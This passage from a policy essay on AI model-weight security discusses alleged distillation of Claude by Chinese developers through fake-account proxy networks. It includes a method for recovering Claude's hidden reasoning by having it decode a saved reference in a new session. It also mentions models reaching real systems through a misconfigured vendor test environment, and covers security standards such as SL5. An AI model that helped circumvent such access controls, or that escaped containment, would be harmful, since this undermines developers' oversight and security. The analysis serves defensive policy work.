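| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools and computers, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through proxy services, which resell access using large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary customers' requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind finished answers, which makes good training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

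Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It didn't release the underlying records, and it had an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and used the same post to argue for export controls on chips.

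Google and OpenAI made claims similar to Anthropic's in February (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). In September, three American security agencies accused the three Chinese companies Anthropic had named, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). OpenAI made a further accusation against Moonshot later that month (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). These accusers aren't neutral either, and they share information with one another, but their combined claims make it hard to believe that Anthropic invented the campaigns.

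None of the three companies had replied publicly when the news site TechInformed covered the February accusation. Moonshot later denied distilling American models to make Kimi K3 and credited its own work on the model's architecture, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who joked that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's.

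Xian's point about timing is a fair reply to the claim that K3 depended on Fable, but it is weaker than it looks. Fable already had customers before the American government's June order made Anthropic switch it off, and 1 July was only the date it returned. His reply also doesn't address the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, which involved earlier models.

China's Ministry of Commerce defended the companies in July, saying in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the accusations had no evidence behind them and that many American companies distil Chinese models. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use around the world and threatened countermeasures. Developers do commonly distil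 their own models, but Anthropic objects to distilling someone else's secretly and through fake accounts.

The campaigns seem to have grown since February. In September, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, over nine times the February total for all three companies. It also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both extracted Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning. The two companies saved the reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

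It's hard to say how much of a model's ability can be transferred by distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these developers collected. It also found that a distilled model could get better at dangerous tasks even if the exchanges had little to do with those tasks. The website Just Security cites a Brookings Institution view that distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers get close to the frontier with much less computing power.

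But distillation can't replace a developer's own training. Assuming an average of 2,000 tokens per exchange, which is a guess, 151 million exchanges contain about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 50 times as many. Kimi K3 also did badly on the hardest hacking tasks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may be the reason. This is plausible because a student model learns from the teacher model's answers, and a well-guarded teacher refuses the most dangerous questions.

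Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos, which it offers only to selected customers. A rival that wants Mythos, or a model still in training, would have to steal it. Distillation therefore lowers the value of stealing models that are on sale but barely affects the value of stealing the most closely held ones.

Distillation also makes developers' models more alike, which strengthens the weakest-link argument. If Alibaba copies part of Claude's ability into Qwen, protecting that ability also depends on Alibaba's security. If a developer publishes a model it distilled, others can get the model without stealing it.

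### Shared suppliers

A lapse at one company can also affect its rivals directly, because developers use many of the same suppliers. In 2026, Anthropic's models reached real computer systems through a misconfigured test environment at an outside company. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three developers involved one vendor. These were failures to contain AI models, and nobody stole weights. But a thief who got into such a vendor might learn about several developers' systems at once, much as the hackers who broke into Mercor obtained details that later helped outsiders reach Mythos.

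Criminals already exploit suppliers in this way. Anthropic describes a group that broke into one online software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers. The group then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. AI developers also buy ordinary business software, though Anthropic doesn't say that any were among the victims.

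A shared supplier can hurt the best-protected developer most. Suppose that in the earlier example an attacker has a 3 percent yearly chance of breaking into a supplier through which it could steal all five models. The best-protected developer's risk rises from 2 to about 5 percent, so most of its risk comes from a company it doesn't control. The chance that at least one model is stolen rises only from 47 to 49 percent.

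Anthropic depends on a rival more directly, because it runs Claude in data centres that belong to xAI's owner, SpaceX. If security in these data centres were as careless as xAI's, a thief could steal Claude from them, even if xAI's own models were worth nothing to the thief.

### Why a developer may not want to spend alone

Nevo argues that a developer that invests heavily in security falls behind its rivals. Whether this is true depends on how much the security slows its research. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and has a 15 percent chance each year of losing that lead to a theft. Theft then sets it back by an average of 0.15 × 6, or 0.9 months a year. Security that prevented every theft but slowed research by 10 percent would set the developer back 1.2 months a year, so a developer that cared only about its lead would reject it. If the same security slowed research by only 5 percent,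 it would set the developer back 0.6 months a year and be worth having.

If a theft would harm outsiders as much as it harms the developer, security measures that slow the developer down would be worth having for society, though not for the developer. Rivals could solve part of the problem by adopting the same measures together, because none of them would then lose ground to the others.

An agreement among American companies wouldn't remove the fear of falling behind Chinese ones. That fear is a good reason to avoid security measures that slow research a lot, but a poor excuse for neglecting basic ones. Scanning for leaked keys or making passwords expire takes almost no research time, so competition can't explain why xAI did neither.

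### Minimum standards

Some remedies improve security at the worst-protected developers, and others improve the best protection that any developer can achieve. The weakest-link argument favours the first kind, but the second matters more for a model that only the leading developer has.

The most direct way to improve the least protected developer's security is a minimum standard. Varian compares two legal rules for weakest-link problems. Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm its failure causes, however careful it was. The others then expect compensation, which weakens their own reasons to be careful. Under a negligence rule, a court sets a level of due care, and only parties that fall below it pay. Varian shows that the negligence rule can lead everyone to the ideal level of care, since meeting the standard avoids liability and exceeding it brings no further benefit.

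A good standard for securing model weights could copy the approach of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which covers misuse and includes only defences that some developers already use. For weights, these might include two-person approval, expiring logins and limits on outgoing data. A developer could hardly call such measures impossible when a competitor already has them, but someone would have to check compliance.

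An American law could require xAI to meet the standard, and the government could also require it in federal contracts. FAR.AI suggests using public procurement this way for safeguards. xAI's Defense Department contract would give it a reason to comply.

American rules have much less force over Chinese developers. Uren quotes Anthropic's argument that Alibaba's New York listing makes it answerable to American regulators, but he doubts that the US government will risk relations with China over distillation. Chinese regulators could impose requirements on all eight Chinese developers by adding rules for model weights to the graded protection scheme.

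### Sharing information

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit that leading developers fund to work on safety and security. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum director's testimony to Congress, lists six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six have signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses, threats and worrying abilities in advanced models. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

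Sharing could stop an attacker from using the same method on one developer after another. It could also help against distillation, since a banned proxy network tends to move to another company's model. But the Forum mostly connects developers that are already fairly well protected, so it does little for the least protected ones. Meserole also asks for clearer guidance on what companies can share under competition and export-control law.

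xAI would gain a lot from joining, because the other members could warn it about attacks it might not notice itself. Chinese developers are unlikely to become members. The Forum treats distillation by foreign rivals as a security threat, and Anthropic would hardly explain its detection methods to companies that it accuses of evading them. A separate channel for a few urgent problems, such as a serious flaw in software that everyone uses, seems more realistic.

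### Government help

Nevo proposes that the American government attack important AI systems in quarterly exercises, with the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA using methods that commercial testers can't. The companies would then have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. He also wants agencies to share more intelligence, give key staff security clearances and help screen employees.

These measures could improve security at the least protected developers, the best protected, or both, depending on who gets them. Testing xAI first would probably find more easily fixed weaknesses than testing Anthropic first, but an agency that chose by strategic importance alone might test Anthropic first.

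Nevo's largest project is meant to raise the highest level of security available to AI developers. He proposes pilot facilities, then full-scale data centres built to SL5, which the government would own and run with private partners at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. xAI could use one with the government's permission, but Chinese developers could get comparable help only from their own state.

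### The SL5 standard

In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft of a standard for SL5, the highest security level. Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips with the right security features.

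Under the draft, a developer would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit within that network in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building and running only approved software. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent anyone from copying the weights out even if every other defence failed. Staff would go through five levels of vetting, and the most sensitive areas would require two people to be present.

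The draft acknowledges several unresolved problems. Private companies may be unable to vet staff well enough without the government's help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. That would be a serious problem for developers that rent capacity from many providers.

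In the five-developer calculation, SL5 at the best-protected company would lower the total risk by only about one percentage point, even if it eliminated that company's 2 percent risk. But Thiergart and colleagues are mainly concerned with a developer close to automating AI research. That developer might be the only one with such a capable model for months, and during that time only its own security would matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that on the present course SL5 will probably arrive too late to protect such a developer.

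The draft's provisional list of contributors includes security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as former Google staff, but nobody from xAI or any Chinese developer. The task force was set up for American companies, so xAI could take part. Chinese developers can read the published draft, but many of its measures depend on suppliers and government help they would have to find in China.

### Which remedies reach whom

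| Remedy | Mainly raises | Would it reach xAI? | Could it reach Chinese developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard in law or government contracts | Floor | Yes, if the United States adopts one | Through Chinese rules |
| Frontier Model Forum | Security of existing members | Only if it joins | Probably not |
| Government tests and intelligence | Floor or ceiling | Yes, if agencies include it | From Chinese agencies |
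| SL5 standard | Ceiling | If it chooses to adopt it | As published advice |

xAI is the easier case, because the American government can regulate it, test it and refuse to buy from it. A minimum standard would probably do the most good there.

The United States has conflicting interests in the security of Chinese developers. Its intelligence agencies may want to get into their systems, as the NSA did at Huawei, and better defences would make that harder. But a weakness that lets in the NSA can also let in a criminal gang, and a dangerous model stolen in Beijing could be used to harm people anywhere. Publishing advice on basic security is a reasonable compromise, because it would help a 200-person startup keep out criminals without making it much harder for a leading intelligence service to get in.
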